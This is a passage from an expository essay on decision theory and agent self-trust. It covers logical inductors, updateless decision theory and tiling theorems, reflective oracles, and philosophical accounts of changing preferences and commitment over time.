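Eₙ[ 1(φₙ) × Ind(P_f(n)(φₙ) > pₙ) ] ≳ pₙ × Eₙ[ Ind(P_f(n)(φₙ) > pₙ) ]

The symbols have the following meanings:

- n is the present day, and φₙ is the sentence that the agent is considering on that day, from a list that a fast program can write out.
- f(n) is the later day to whose beliefs the agent is deferring, and P_f(n)(φₙ) is the probability it will give φₙ on that day.
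- pₙ is a threshold, such as 0.95.
- Eₙ is the value that the agent expects a quantity to have, by its beliefs on day n.
- 1(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false.
- Ind is a soft test of whether the later probability is above the threshold. It is 0 up to the threshold, rises steadily to 1 over a short interval of length δₙ, and stays at 1 after that.
- ≳ means that the left side may fall short of the right, but only by an amount that shrinks to nothing as n grows.

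Suppose φₙ is the sentence "a simulation of wire-bending machine number n runs for a million steps without jamming". The agent hasn't run the simulation and thinks φₙ is 50 per cent likely to be true. It expects Ind to be 0.4, roughly meaning it sees a 40 per cent chance of later being more than 95 per cent confident in φₙ. By the theorem, it must assign a probability of at least about 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38 to being that confident later *and* right. If it learned that it was going to be that confident, it should therefore become about 95 per cent confident now.

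The soft test matters because of sentences like G. Let φₙ be "my probability for φₙ on day f(n) will be below 0.5". If the agent learned that its later probability would be at least 0.5, it would know that φₙ was false, so it shouldn't defer to its later self. The theorem with a sharp threshold would require it to defer, and would therefore be false. With the soft test, the agent learns its later probability only approximately, so it can't tell which side of 0.5 it is on and has no advantage over its later self.

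The theorem doesn't guarantee anything about a particular day. *Logical Induction* points out that someone could ruin an inductor's beliefs on the 23rd day, for instance by setting every probability to 0, and it would still be a logical inductor. A paperclip agent that has to decide on the 23rd day whether to build its successor can't rely on a result about what happens as the number of days grows. Garrabrant and colleagues also describe the algorithm as impractical, because it uses resources inefficiently and has poor convergence bounds.

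The theorem also covers only beliefs, not decisions. To choose between ordering wire and melting down the factory, an agent has to estimate what would happen if it did each. But its program already determines which it will do, so one of the estimates is about something logically impossible. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* leaves open whether logical inductors have sensible beliefs about such cases.

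### Accurate beliefs and unwanted choices

Even an agent that expects its later beliefs to be perfectly accurate may want to prevent its later choices. Demski and colleagues introduce updateless decision theory (UDT) with a problem called counterfactual mugging, in which a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for 10 dollars. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent 100 dollars, but only if the agent would have paid after heads.

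Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 100 = 45 dollars, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. But after heads, paying costs 10 dollars, so an agent that updates on the coin will refuse. Such an agent isn't reflectively consistent, because on Monday it would like to force its Tuesday self to pay, even though its Tuesday self will be right about the coin.

UDT never updates in this way. It evaluates each possible response from the agent's prior, meaning the beliefs it had before it observed anything, and so it pays. Wei Dai proposed the first version in 2009. In this version, now called UDT 1.0, the agent chooses its response to each observation separately:

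π*(o) = the action a with the highest E[u, given π*(o) = a]

Here o is the observation, u is the agent's utility, π* is the policy the agent actually follows, and E is the expected value under the agent's prior. Demski and colleagues call each observation-response pair a *policy-point*, so UDT 1.0 chooses one policy-point at a time.

### The red and green buttons

An agent that makes each choice separately can go wrong. Suppose someone asks the agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, and then asks again, telling it that this is the second time. The agent knows it will get 10 dollars if it presses green both times, 5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise.

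Suppose UDT 1.0's prior gives an 80 per cent chance that the other press is red, regardless of what it presses now. Pressing red is then worth 0.8 × 5 = 4 dollars and pressing green is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2, so it presses red. It reasons the same way at the other press, so it gets 5 dollars instead of the 10 it would get by pressing green both times. It makes this mistake whenever its probability for the other press being red is above 2/3. If nobody told the agent which press it was on, both presses would be responses to the same observation, and UDT 1.0 would always choose green.

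Dai's UDT 1.1 corrects this by comparing whole policies:

π* = the policy π with the highest E[u, given π* = π]

The four possible policies are worth 10, 5, 0 and 0 dollars, so the agent presses green twice.

UDT 1.0 might also edit itself at the first press. If it can press green and, in the same action, rewire itself to press green the second time, doing so is worth 10 dollars, compared with the 4 it expects from pressing red. Any theorem showing that UDT 1.0 has no reason to modify itself must therefore assume that such coordination problems don't arise.

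### Two simple tiling theorems

Demski and colleagues try to show when a UDT agent has no reason to edit itself. They compare each policy with its *effective policy*, which behaves the same from the outside but contains no self-modification. Suppose the paperclip agent rewires its own circuits with a soldering iron on Monday, which makes it cut wire into staples on Tuesday. Under the effective policy, it only pretends to use the soldering iron on Monday but still cuts the wire into staples on Tuesday. Demski and colleagues assume that removing the edits one by one always leads to a single effective policy, which rules out endless loops of edits.

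The first theorem needs one assumption, Policy Fairness, which is that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. Expected utility may depend on what an agent does, such as walking east, but not on how it comes to do it, such as by running a program written in C++. Each policy that involves self-modification then has the same expected utility as its effective policy, which involves none, so UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy.

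This also changes the earlier case of Alice, who helps the paperclip agent only if she can see that it will reward her. UDT 1.1 chooses the policy of rewarding her because that policy is worth 900 paperclips and not rewarding her is worth none. The agent therefore doesn't have to edit itself to win her help. But if Alice responds only to the edit, Policy Fairness fails and the agent may still want to edit itself.

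Demski and colleagues find the first theorem unsatisfying because one calculation settles every choice in advance. This leaves no later agent to trust, so the theorem avoids the Vingean principle. A real agent also could not choose every policy-point at once.

The second theorem is about UDT 1.0 and adds an assumption called Policy Coordination. It requires that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of its actions must also look at least as good by itself as the agent's own action. The button case violates this assumption because pressing green both times is the better policy, but each green press looks worse by itself.

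With this assumption, the proof is by contradiction. It starts by supposing that UDT 1.0 strictly prefers an edit to every other kind of action. By Policy Fairness, the agent's effective policy is as good as its actual policy. By Policy Coordination, the effective policy's action must then look at least as good as the edit. That action isn't an edit, so the agent can't strictly prefer the edit. The agent therefore trusts itself only because the theorem assumes that its separate choices together form a good policy. Demski and colleagues call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable".

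### The third theorem

The third theorem replaces Policy Coordination with assumptions about how the agent reasons about its own decisions. Suppose the agent is at observation o and considers an edit m, which would force the response s to a later observation o′. Let m̂ be an action that looks the same as m from outside but edits nothing. V(a) is the agent's expected utility if it does a at o, and V(a, a′) is its expected utility if it also does a′ at o′. The theorem has five assumptions:

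- Limited Self-Modification: each edit changes one policy-point, and can't force another edit.
- Fine-Grained Fairness: making the edit is exactly as good as pretending to make it and later giving the forced response anyway.
- Faith in Joint Argmax: the agent expects at least as much from "whichever later action belongs to the best pair of actions" as it expects from that pair when it considers the two actions by name.
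- Action Coordination: the agent is certain that the later action that looks best by itself is also the one that belongs to the best pair.
- Knowledge of Decision Procedure: the agent is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0, although it needn't know which actions this will lead to.

The proof is a chain of comparisons, in which "ordinary" means that an action isn't an edit:

1. V(m) = V(m̂, s), by Fine-Grained Fairness.
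2. This is no more than the highest V(a, s) for any ordinary action a, because m̂ is one of those actions.
3. That is no more than the highest V(a, a′), because the agent can now choose the later response as well.
4. That is no more than the agent can expect from its best ordinary action now if its later action is "whichever one belongs to the best pair". This is Faith in Joint Argmax.
5. By Action Coordination, the agent can replace this description of its later action with "whichever one looks best by itself".
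6. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent already knows that its later action will fit that description, so it can drop the condition. What remains is the highest V(a) for any ordinary action a.

V(m) is therefore no higher than the value of the best ordinary action, and the agent has no reason to make the edit. The theorem is consistent with the Vingean principle because the agent only needs to know how it will decide at o′, not what it will do there.

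### Testing the assumptions

Faith in Joint Argmax is the hardest of these assumptions to accept. Suppose that on Tuesday the paperclip agent will bend a coil of wire into either small clips or large ones. Under its prior, it expects 900 paperclips if it makes small ones and 700 if it makes large ones, so UDT 1.0 will make small ones. But on Monday the agent may not be certain how Tuesday's calculation will come out. If it assigns a 75 per cent chance to choosing small clips, it expects 0.75 × 900 + 0.25 × 700 = 850 paperclips from leaving the choice until Tuesday. It would expect 900 from an edit that forced it to make small clips, so it would make the edit.

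The assumption rules this out by requiring the agent to expect at least 900 from its Tuesday choice, whatever that choice turns out to be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They think it almost violates the Vingean principle, because the agent doesn't have to know its later action but must estimate that action's value as well as if it did.

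A smaller error does less damage. Every step after the fourth is an equality, so if the agent undervalues its later choice by 50 paperclips, it will prefer the edit by at most 50. If carrying out the edit would lose more than 50 paperclips, the agent will not make it. In practice, then, the agent's trust in its later choices may only need to be roughly right.

Usually, though, we trust our later selves because they will have had longer to think. If the agent could find out by Tuesday which size of clip was better, leaving the choice open might well be worth more than 900. But UDT 1.0 gives the agent no such advantage, because it judges Tuesday's actions by the same prior as Monday's.

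Action Coordination fails in the button case, as any workable assumption must. Red looks best by itself, but green is part of the best pair. An earlier version of the theorem made the stronger assumption that learning one of the agent's actions would never change which other action was best. That would also exclude many harmless cases, since people often choose a second action to fit the first.

Limited Self-Modification excludes the staples edit, which changes far more than one policy-point. Demski and colleagues expect that a much weaker restriction would suffice, but that agents that learn from experience would still need some restriction. The consequences of a permanent change never end, so an agent can't observe them all to learn whether the change was a good idea.

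The proof also uses expectations about expectations, so the agent's probability function has to assign probabilities to claims about itself. Christiano and his co-authors showed that a function can do this consistently, but no computer could calculate their function.

### Updateless agents that have to think

Logical induction is the natural replacement, since it is computable and handles self-reference, but it doesn't combine easily with UDT. A logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything because it has done little computation, and a UDT agent would follow the plans that looked best by those beliefs. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes a proposed compromise, in which the agent changes some of its probabilities without fully updating on the evidence.

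Demski and colleagues want an agent that acts as if it had updated unless it has a good reason not to. They illustrate this with a counterfactual mugging in which the coin may be biased, with every degree of bias equally likely. The agent first sees 20 practice tosses. If all of them land heads, the chance of another head is 21/22, and paying is worth (21/22) × (−10) + (1/22) × 100 = −5 dollars. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after seeing those 20 heads, UDT refuses to pay, just as an agent that updates would. It would pay if the chance of heads were below 10/11. But if the predictor considers what the agent would do after every possible run of practice tosses, UDT pays regardless of what it saw, as though the coin were fair.

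Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat the results of its own thinking in the same way, but it is unclear what counts as an observation when the agent has only been thinking. They suggest using its complete state of belief as the observation. But a sentence that lists all the agent's current probabilities is much longer than any sentence it currently gives a probability to, so the agent has no beliefs about what it might come to think. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified form of logical induction that supplies these missing beliefs. Demski and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that a tiling theorem will follow with some further conditions. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski mentions that Eisenstat has a limited tiling result for decision theories based on logical induction.

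Demski's follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), relaxes a different part of the model. *Understanding Trust* treats edits as a separate kind of action that always works as expected, whereas the later paper allows any action to have some chance of disrupting the agent's reasoning. For example, a paperclip agent that moves a heavy coil past its own computer should consider what would happen if it dropped the coil, even though it isn't trying to edit itself. Demski regards this as an incremental improvement.

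According to notes that Demski posted as abramdemski (2025), the idea for the paper came from Scott Garrabrant, who suggested letting different instances of a UDT agent communicate. Communication would help in the button case. If the agent could leave itself a message that it had pressed green the first time, pressing green again would be worth 10 dollars and pressing red nothing.

### Agents that predict their own policy

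Another approach is to give the agent a model of the world that includes the agent. This is difficult because an agent that considers every computable world usually can't be computed itself, so none of the worlds it considers contains an agent like it.

Jessica Taylor, Paul Christiano and Benja Fallenstein developed a way round this called a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about how likely a program is to produce a given output, even if the program consults the oracle. For example, a program might ask whether its own output is more likely than not to be 1, and then do the opposite of what the answer implies. No fixed answer can be right, but the oracle may answer at random in borderline cases. If the oracle says yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, which is exactly on the border.

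Agents with such an oracle can form consistent beliefs about themselves and each other. But *Seeking Collaborators* points out that the oracle doesn't solve the problem of trusting a successor whose choices an agent can't foresee, because it lets the agent look ahead to the result of any computation. Nobody knows how to build such an oracle, and the physical world doesn't seem to allow one.

Marcus Hutter's AIXI is an idealised agent that considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and plans to get as much reward as possible. It treats its own policy as outside the environment. Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead predicts its own later actions from what it has done so far, and picks its next action on the assumption that it will behave as predicted. It still keeps its beliefs about itself separate from those about the environment.

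In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) remove this separation. Their agents form beliefs about whole *universes*, each of which includes both the agent and everything around it. The agent uses a single model to predict what it will observe and what it will do, and it updates on its own actions as well as its observations.

These predictions become accurate if the agent's prior has a *grain of truth*, meaning it gives the real universe a probability above zero. Suppose the agent starts with a 1 per cent probability for a correct model that predicts each of its daily choices with certainty, and 99 per cent for a model that treats each choice as a coin toss. After ten days, the correct model has a probability of about 91 per cent. If its probability had started at zero, it would have stayed at zero. Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles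 to construct a prior that includes all computable universes as well as universes containing agents like their own, and prove that it has the grain of truth.

In such a model, the agent's own choices are evidence about how similar agents will choose. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, the agent cooperates because it expects the copy to cooperate if it does. The same reasoning would help with the buttons, because an agent that thought its two presses were 90 per cent likely to match would value green at $9 (0.9 × $10) and red at $4.50 (0.9 × $5), and would press green. UDT 1.0 would also press green with that prior, so a model that includes the agent could provide the coordination that the tiling theorems have to assume.

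It can't guarantee that coordination, though. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents respond almost optimally to their own beliefs, including beliefs about how their choices relate to those of others. Those beliefs could still be wrong about actions the agents never take. An agent that always presses red will learn to predict perfectly that it presses red, but it may never find out that if it had pressed green, it would have done so both times.

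## Choosing now when your preferences will change

An agent can predict its later choices perfectly and still want to prevent them, because its preferences may change before then. This can happen even if nobody edits the agent.

### A preference that reverses

*Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955) concludes that someone who makes the best plan they can today generally won't follow it later, even if everything turns out as expected.

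Suppose an agent assigns a value of A/(1 + D) to a reward of size A that is D days away. It can have 50 on day 10 or 100 on day 12. The table gives the value of each reward on four different days.

| Day | Value of 50 on day 10 | Value of 100 on day 12 | Preferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 7.7 | 100 |
| 8 | 16.7 | 20 | 100 |
| 9 | 25 | 25 | Either |
| 10 | 50 | 33.3 | 50 |

By day 10, the agent has learned nothing new about the rewards, and its formula hasn't changed. Far in advance, waiting two extra days lowers a reward's value by only about 15 per cent, from 1/11 to 1/13 of its size, but on day 10 the same wait lowers it by two-thirds.

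Strotz proved that if the discount depends only on how far away a reward is, plans stay consistent only when each extra day lowers the reward's value by the same proportion. If an agent multiplies by 0.8 for each day, then a reward of 100 on day 12 is always worth 1.28 times as much as a reward of 50 on day 10, so the agent never switches to preferring the earlier one. Discounts based on the calendar date cause no reversal either. If someone gives extra weight to champagne on 26 September because it is their birthday, that weight stays the same as the day approaches.

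On day 0, the agent has reason to interfere with its later self. If it does nothing, it will end up with 50, which it now values at 4.5. If it binds itself to wait, it will get 100, which it now values at 7.7. It should therefore pay up to about 3.1 then for a contract that forces it to wait. But on day 10 it would pay up to 16.7 to get out of that contract, so someone could charge it once for the contract and again for release from it.

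The agent could also solve the problem by editing itself to keep its day 0 weights, so that it always counts rewards on day 10 at 1/11 and rewards on day 12 at 1/13. It would then have no reason to change its plan or edit itself again. The original agent is not reflectively consistent, because on day 0 it disapproves of a successor that uses its own formula. Hibbard's proof that an agent will keep its policy assumes a constant discount factor, so it doesn't cover this case.

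### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

Decision theorists distinguish three ways of dealing with such a reversal. A *naive* chooser picks the plan that looks best now and assumes it will follow through. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what it will later want, rules out plans it won't carry out, and picks the best of the rest. A *resolute* chooser makes a plan and sticks to it, even when it would prefer something else.

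With the two rewards, naive and sophisticated choosers both end up with 50 unless they can commit themselves in advance, but only the sophisticated chooser expects this. In 1976 the economist Peter Hammond discussed a case in which the two choose differently. Someone would most like to take a drug for a while and then stop, would next prefer never to take it, and would least like to become addicted. Once they have started, however, they will prefer to continue.

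The naive chooser starts, intending to stop, and becomes addicted. The sophisticated chooser never starts. The resolute chooser starts and stops as planned, which is the best result by the original preferences, provided it can stop.

Strotz recommended two sophisticated strategies, which were to bind oneself or to choose only among plans that one will follow. He bound himself by having his university salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, although this gave up interest that would have been useful to him. He thought it irrational to follow an old plan just because it had once been best, so he would have rejected resolute choice. An updateless agent is resolute in a different situation, where new information would otherwise make it abandon a good policy. On day 10 the agent has no new information, and the plan is worse by its present preferences.

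Changing preferences don't always affect behaviour. Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, give conditions under which naive and sophisticated choosers make the same plan and never revise it, and so act exactly like someone whose tastes never change.

### Forecasts of belief

So far, the day-0 agent has treated its later preference as an obstacle. But people often treat a forecast of their later attitude as a reason to change their present one. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle of this kind for beliefs in 1984, called Reflection:

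Cr₀(A, given Cr₁(A) = r) = r

Here Cr₀(A) is the agent's present degree of belief in A, and Cr₁(A) is its later one. If the agent supposes that it will later be 90 per cent confident of rain, on that supposition it should be 90 per cent confident now. If it isn't sure what it will think, its present confidence should equal the average of the levels of confidence it might have later, weighted by how likely it thinks each is. The self-trust theorem for logical inductors is an approximate version of this principle.

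Reflection fails when an agent expects to reason badly. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) discusses David Christensen's example of a drug called LSQ, which makes people 99 per cent confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone about to take LSQ should not adopt that confidence now.

Van Fraassen argued that anyone who violates Reflection will accept a series of bets that guarantees a loss. Suppose you think there is an even chance that you will take LSQ, and only a 1 per cent chance that you could fly if you did. A bookmaker pays you 1 cent for a ticket that you must redeem for a dollar if you can fly, with the deal cancelled if you don't take the drug. If you take it, you will gladly buy the ticket back for 99 cents, losing 98 cents on the ticket. The bookmaker also has you bet 49 cents at even odds that you will take the drug. You then lose 49 cents whether or not you take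 the drug, although each bet seemed fair when you made it.

Briggs argues that this loss is a sign of self-doubt, not inconsistent beliefs, because you lose money by rightly suspecting that you may become irrational. Briggs therefore restricts Reflection to agents who are certain that they will learn only truths and will *conditionalise* on them, which means coming to believe what they previously believed on the supposition that those truths held.

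Few agents can be certain of this, so Briggs also gives a version that corrects for expected mistakes:

Cr₀(A, given Cr₁(A) = r) = r − Dᵣ

Dᵣ is the amount by which the agent expects its later confidence to exceed what its evidence supports. For example, your friend Persi will tell you how a fair coin landed. You are 90 per cent sure that he knows and isn't just guessing, but he is so persuasive that you will believe him completely. If he says heads, the chance of heads is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, but you will be certain, so Dᵣ is 0.05. If you suppose now that you will become certain of heads, you should therefore be 95 per cent confident of heads under that supposition.

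Van Fraassen (1995) generalised his principle and answered his critics, whose examples mostly resembled the case of Ulysses, who foresaw that he would lose his judgement when he heard the sirens. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, describes Reflection as a principle about learning, or about favourable changes of belief in general.

### Forecasts of desire

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, states a similar principle for desires. Let Des₁(X) be how desirable X is to an agent now, and Des₂(X) how desirable it will be later. Desire Reflection requires that

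Des₁(X) = E₁[Des₂(X)]

where E₁ is the value that the agent now expects. An agent should therefore not be able to foresee that it will regret its decisions.

You can satisfy Desire Reflection even if you know your tastes will change, for example from preferring bananas today to preferring oranges tomorrow. You violate the principle only if you now want a banana for tomorrow's lunch, knowing that by tomorrow morning you will want an orange for that lunch.

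Arntzenius shows how such a violation could cost you money. By default, a merchant will bring you orange juice the day after tomorrow. Today you would pay 10 cents to change the order to coffee, and tomorrow you will pay 10 cents to change it back. The merchant makes 20 cents, and you get the juice you would have had anyway. If you foresee the second payment, you can avoid the loss by refusing to make the first, but Arntzenius still finds something worrying about preferences that switch like this.

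He relies only on the weaker principle that conditionalising on new evidence should not by itself cause a violation. Suppose a friend who shares your values and initial beliefs has learned something they aren't allowed to tell you. If they can still advise you what to do, you should follow their advice. A better-informed later self who shares your values is in the same position as this friend.

Arntzenius uses the weaker principle to criticise evidential decision theory, which rates acts by what they indicate as well as by what they cause. In a small version of Newcomb's problem, Mary can take box A alone or both boxes. Box B holds 1 dollar. Box A holds 10 dollars if a predictor with 90 per cent accuracy expected her to take it alone, and nothing otherwise. On this theory, taking only box A is worth 9 dollars and taking both is worth 2. But Mary knows that once she has seen what is in the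 boxes, taking both will look better by a dollar, whatever she sees. *Desire Reflection*, a reply to Arntzenius, offers a proof that Reflection for belief implies a conditional version for desire if the agent expects no "knocks on the head". On this version, if Mary supposes that a box will have a certain value for her later, it should have that value for her now, on that supposition. Mary satisfies this version, since she already agrees that if box A holds 10 dollars, taking both would get her 11. Evidential decision theory therefore violates only Arntzenius's principle, which averages over what she might see.

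Neither principle justifies following a later self whose values are different. Harman (2009) examines a common argument for doing so in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*: "If I do this, I'll be glad I did it, so I should do it." This seems a good reason to spend an evening working on a paper instead of going to the cinema, but a bad reason for a fourteen-year-old to have a child, even if she can correctly predict that she would love the child and would not wish she had waited.

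According to Harman, the mother can admit that her life would have gone better if she had waited, and still reasonably prefer the life that contains her child. Her attachment to a particular person makes this preference reasonable. Harman therefore rejects the explanation that love will distort her judgement. At fourteen she has no such attachment, so the preference would not yet be reasonable.

According to Harman, belief differs from desire because it always aims at the truth, and what is true doesn't depend on when someone believes it. But what it is reasonable for someone to want can change when the people they love change. We can therefore treat a later self as an expert on whether it will rain, but not always on what to want.

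The argument also sometimes supports both options. If the girl waits, she will have a different child in her twenties and be glad about that too. She can't settle the matter by asking which choice would make her *more* glad. Harman describes a mother of four who can barely cope. She shouldn't have a fifth child, even though she would be intensely glad that the child existed if she had it, and only mildly glad that she had been prudent if she didn't.

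The argument works in the case of the evening's writing because finishing the paper is better, which explains both why the writer should do it and why they will be glad they did. Harman treats future gladness as evidence about which choice is better, but as poor evidence when the gladness will come from a new attachment.

### Learning and alteration

These cases suggest that preferences can change in two ways. In *learning*, the agent gains true information or reasons better about what it knows, but it values fully described outcomes as it did before. In *alteration*, its valuation of those outcomes changes. To tell them apart, we can ask whether the agent would already have the later preference if it knew now everything it will know then.

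A paperclip agent that switches to plastic after reading a price list is learning. The staples edit is an alteration. So is the reversal on day 10, because the agent already knew everything relevant about the two rewards. The young mother's change is mostly alteration. Harman's argument about her shows that an alteration need not make anyone irrational or worse, but foreseeing one does not by itself give an agent a reason to adopt the later preference in advance.

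An agent that expects to learn should usually leave its options open, but one that expects its preferences to be altered may have reason to bind itself. Agents often expect both, which Strotz thought was why people don't bind themselves more often. Suppose the agent may learn by day 10 that the person offering 100 has gone bankrupt. If it has bound itself to wait, it then gets nothing. If it hasn't bound itself, it will take the 50 whether or not the person is bankrupt. On day 0 the agent values the 100 at 7.7 and the 50 at about 4.5, so binding is still better if the chance of bankruptcy is below about 41 per cent (0.59 × 7.7 is about 4.5).

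Some changes are hard to classify. Briggs imagines an agnostic who may enrol at William James University, where every professor thinks people may choose what to believe. The agnostic expects to leave 90 per cent confident that God exists. They should treat that confidence as informative if the university will teach them to notice evidence they had overlooked, but ignore it if the university will only lower their standards. If it will teach them to notice a new kind of evidence but also to give it too much weight, they should move part of the way towards 90 per cent.

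Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes a similar but harder case about desire. Cheragh has been planning a novel for five years. Writing it would raise her literary standards, and the finished book would meet her present standards but not her new ones. Whether or not she writes it, she will wish she had chosen otherwise.

Some of this change could be learning. Cheragh might discover that readers can guess her ending by the third chapter, which would bother her now if she knew it. She might also come to value restraint over warmth. If her present self would still prefer warmth after reading the book with full information, that change would be alteration. But she may be unable to appreciate restraint without the years of practice that would also make her prefer it. It is then unclear what it would mean for her present self to have all the information her later self has,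 so the test gives no definite answer.

An agent can estimate how far its later confidence in a belief will exceed what the evidence supports, and correct for this. Cheragh can make a similar correction only if something other than her two sets of standards determines how good the novel is. If nothing does, she can describe both parts of the change but can't calculate how far to defer to her later self.

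### Whose preferences should decide

When an agent's preferences are going to change, the simplest rule is to consult only its present ones. An agent can follow this rule and still consider its future. Erik, another of Pettigrew's characters, can pay an extra £50 into his pension for a trip to a theme park when he is ninety. He would enjoy the trip now but probably won't then. If he now wants his ninety-year-old self to have a good time, his present preferences are enough to explain why he should keep his money.

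The rule has stranger results if he doesn't care about that. The philosopher Thomas Nagel described someone who wants today to eat a persimmon tomorrow but will soon lose the desire, and thought it plainly irrational to act on it. *A defense of humeanism from Nagel's persimmon* defends the view that an agent has reason to do only what serves its current desires, and argues that this view can still explain prudent behaviour. Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, partly accepts Parfit's objection, on the grounds that our future reasons sometimes have authority over what we decide now.

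The rule also allows an agent to impose its present values on a later self who rejects them. *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) describes a young Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates in several years and intends to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to, which he does in middle age. He had told her that if he lost his ideals, she should think that he had ceased to exist and regard the man who asked as only his later self.

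Someone who receives a promise can usually release the person who made it. There are exceptions, as when a smoker has asked a friend to refuse them cigarettes, but in that case addiction clouds the smoker's judgement, whereas the older Russian is thinking clearly. Parfit suggests that his wife may still regard herself as bound, because she made her promise to the young man and only he could release her.

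This relies on the view that a person's survival consists in connections of memory, character and intention, which can be stronger or weaker. If they are weak enough, we can speak of successive selves, much as historians speak of medieval and modern England. Parfit claims only that this view makes the wife's attitude more plausible.

On the same view, the older man could ask why the young socialist, who is nearly a stranger to him, should decide what happens to his land. The young man gets his way because he acts first, which is no evidence that his ideals are better. Strotz had raised a similar difficulty when he described an individual over time as "an infinity of individuals" and asked which of them should have authority.

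The philosopher L. A. Paul adds that people may be unable to know what their later preferences will be like. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul argues that some experiences teach us something we could not have learned without having them, and change what we care about. Becoming a parent may do both. If so, people can't choose rationally by imagining life with a child and assigning it a utility. Paul suggests they could instead decide whether they want to discover what that life and its new preferences would be like.

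Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, denies that pregnancy and parenthood are beyond imagining in this way. Even if they were, Harman argues, a woman could rely on what other people tell her about their value. But parents may be reporting that they are glad their children exist, which doesn't show that having children was the better choice. Even good testimony wouldn't settle whether her current or her later preferences should count. Wanting to discover a new life doesn't settle it either, because that desire is one of her current preferences.

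Bykvist proposes to judge each life by the preferences of the person living it. In Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, someone knows that if they marry they will prefer being single, and that if they stay single they will prefer being married. Suppose they would give these ratings:

| | Rating of married life | Rating of single life |
|---|---|---|
| If they marry | 4 | 6 |
| If they stay single | 7 | 3 |

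On Bykvist's theory, a person's attitude to a life counts only if they would hold it while leading that life. This person would rate married life 4 if married and single life 3 if single, so they should marry, even though they will then wish they hadn't.

This assumes that we can compare ratings made from different points of view. Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes how hard it is to find a stable standard of well-being when the preferences that set it are unstable. The theory also resembles the rule of the hedonistic agent, which switched to a utility function that is always satisfied. The theory seems to recommend taking a pill that would make someone rate any life at 10. But Bykvist is asking what is *prudent*, meaning good for the person. The young socialist might agree that he would be better off as a contented landowner and still want to give the land away, and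 a paperclip agent might have no well-being to protect.

### Weighing past, present and future selves

Pettigrew's answer is to give every self some say. Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, suggests that he should treat himself as a "corporate entity" made up of selves with different values, and choose on behalf of the whole group. In simplified notation, the value of an act a is

V(a) = Σₛ P(s, given a) × Σᵢ αᵢ × Uᵢ(a, s)

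Here s is a possible state of the world, including how the person's values develop in it, and P is the person's present probability for that state if they take action a. Uᵢ is the utility function of the self at time i. The weights αᵢ run from 0 to 1 and add up to 1, and in the full formula they can differ from state to state.

Only the utilities need averaging. All the selves want their beliefs to be true, so none can fairly complain if the present self uses its own probabilities after taking account of what it knows about the others' beliefs. But if it used only its own utilities, the others could fairly complain. Harman gives a similar reason for treating desire differently from belief.

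Pettigrew's example is Aneri, who must choose between training as a police officer and working in conservation. She values conformity more than self-direction, but police work would leave her very little self-direction, and she would find the job frustrating if her values stayed the same. She expects that police work would make her value conformity even more and would then suit her slightly better than conservation suits her now.

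Suppose she rates conservation at 10 now and would still rate it at 10 later if she chose it. She rates police work at 4 now but would rate it at 11 after some years in the job. If α is the weight of her present self and 1 − α the weight of her later self, then

V(conservation) = 10

V(police) = 4α + 11(1 − α) = 11 − 7α

With equal weights, police work scores 7.5 and she should choose conservation. If she gives her present self a weight of 0.1, police work scores 10.3 and she should choose that instead. The choice changes when this weight, α, is 1/7. She might defend a low weight by pointing out that her later self will do the job for decades.

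The result also depends on the units. If the police officer's utilities were scaled up by a factor of two, the 11 would become 22, and police work would score higher with equal weights, 13 to 10. Pettigrew acknowledges that many people doubt whether it makes sense to compare utilities this way, even between selves of the same person, and devotes a chapter to the problem.

The weights themselves can also change. Fernando's pension scheme offers to give 10 per cent of his payments to effective charities after he retires, and he can't reverse the decision once he has made it. He favours this now, but he knows that in retirement he will want the money to go to his children. Suppose he now rates the charity plan at 10 and leaving the money to his children at 5, and that after retirement he will rate them at 4 and 9. If he gives his present self a weight of 0.6 and his retired self 0.4, then

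V(charity) = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6

V(children) = 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 9 = 6.6

He should sign. But once he has retired, he might give his younger self a weight of only 0.2. The charity plan would then score 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2 and his children would score 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 9 = 8.2, so he would cancel the arrangement if he could. Both selves have applied Pettigrew's rule correctly and taken each other's values into account, but the younger one still has reason to stop the older one from cancelling.

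Strotz illustrated the same problem with a family of brothers, each of whom cares about all of them but gives them different weights. The oldest controls the income from an estate, and one brother dies each year, starting with the oldest. Each new head may change the previous one's plan. Knowing this, the present head might set up a trust that nobody can revoke, or give extra to his favourites while he still can.

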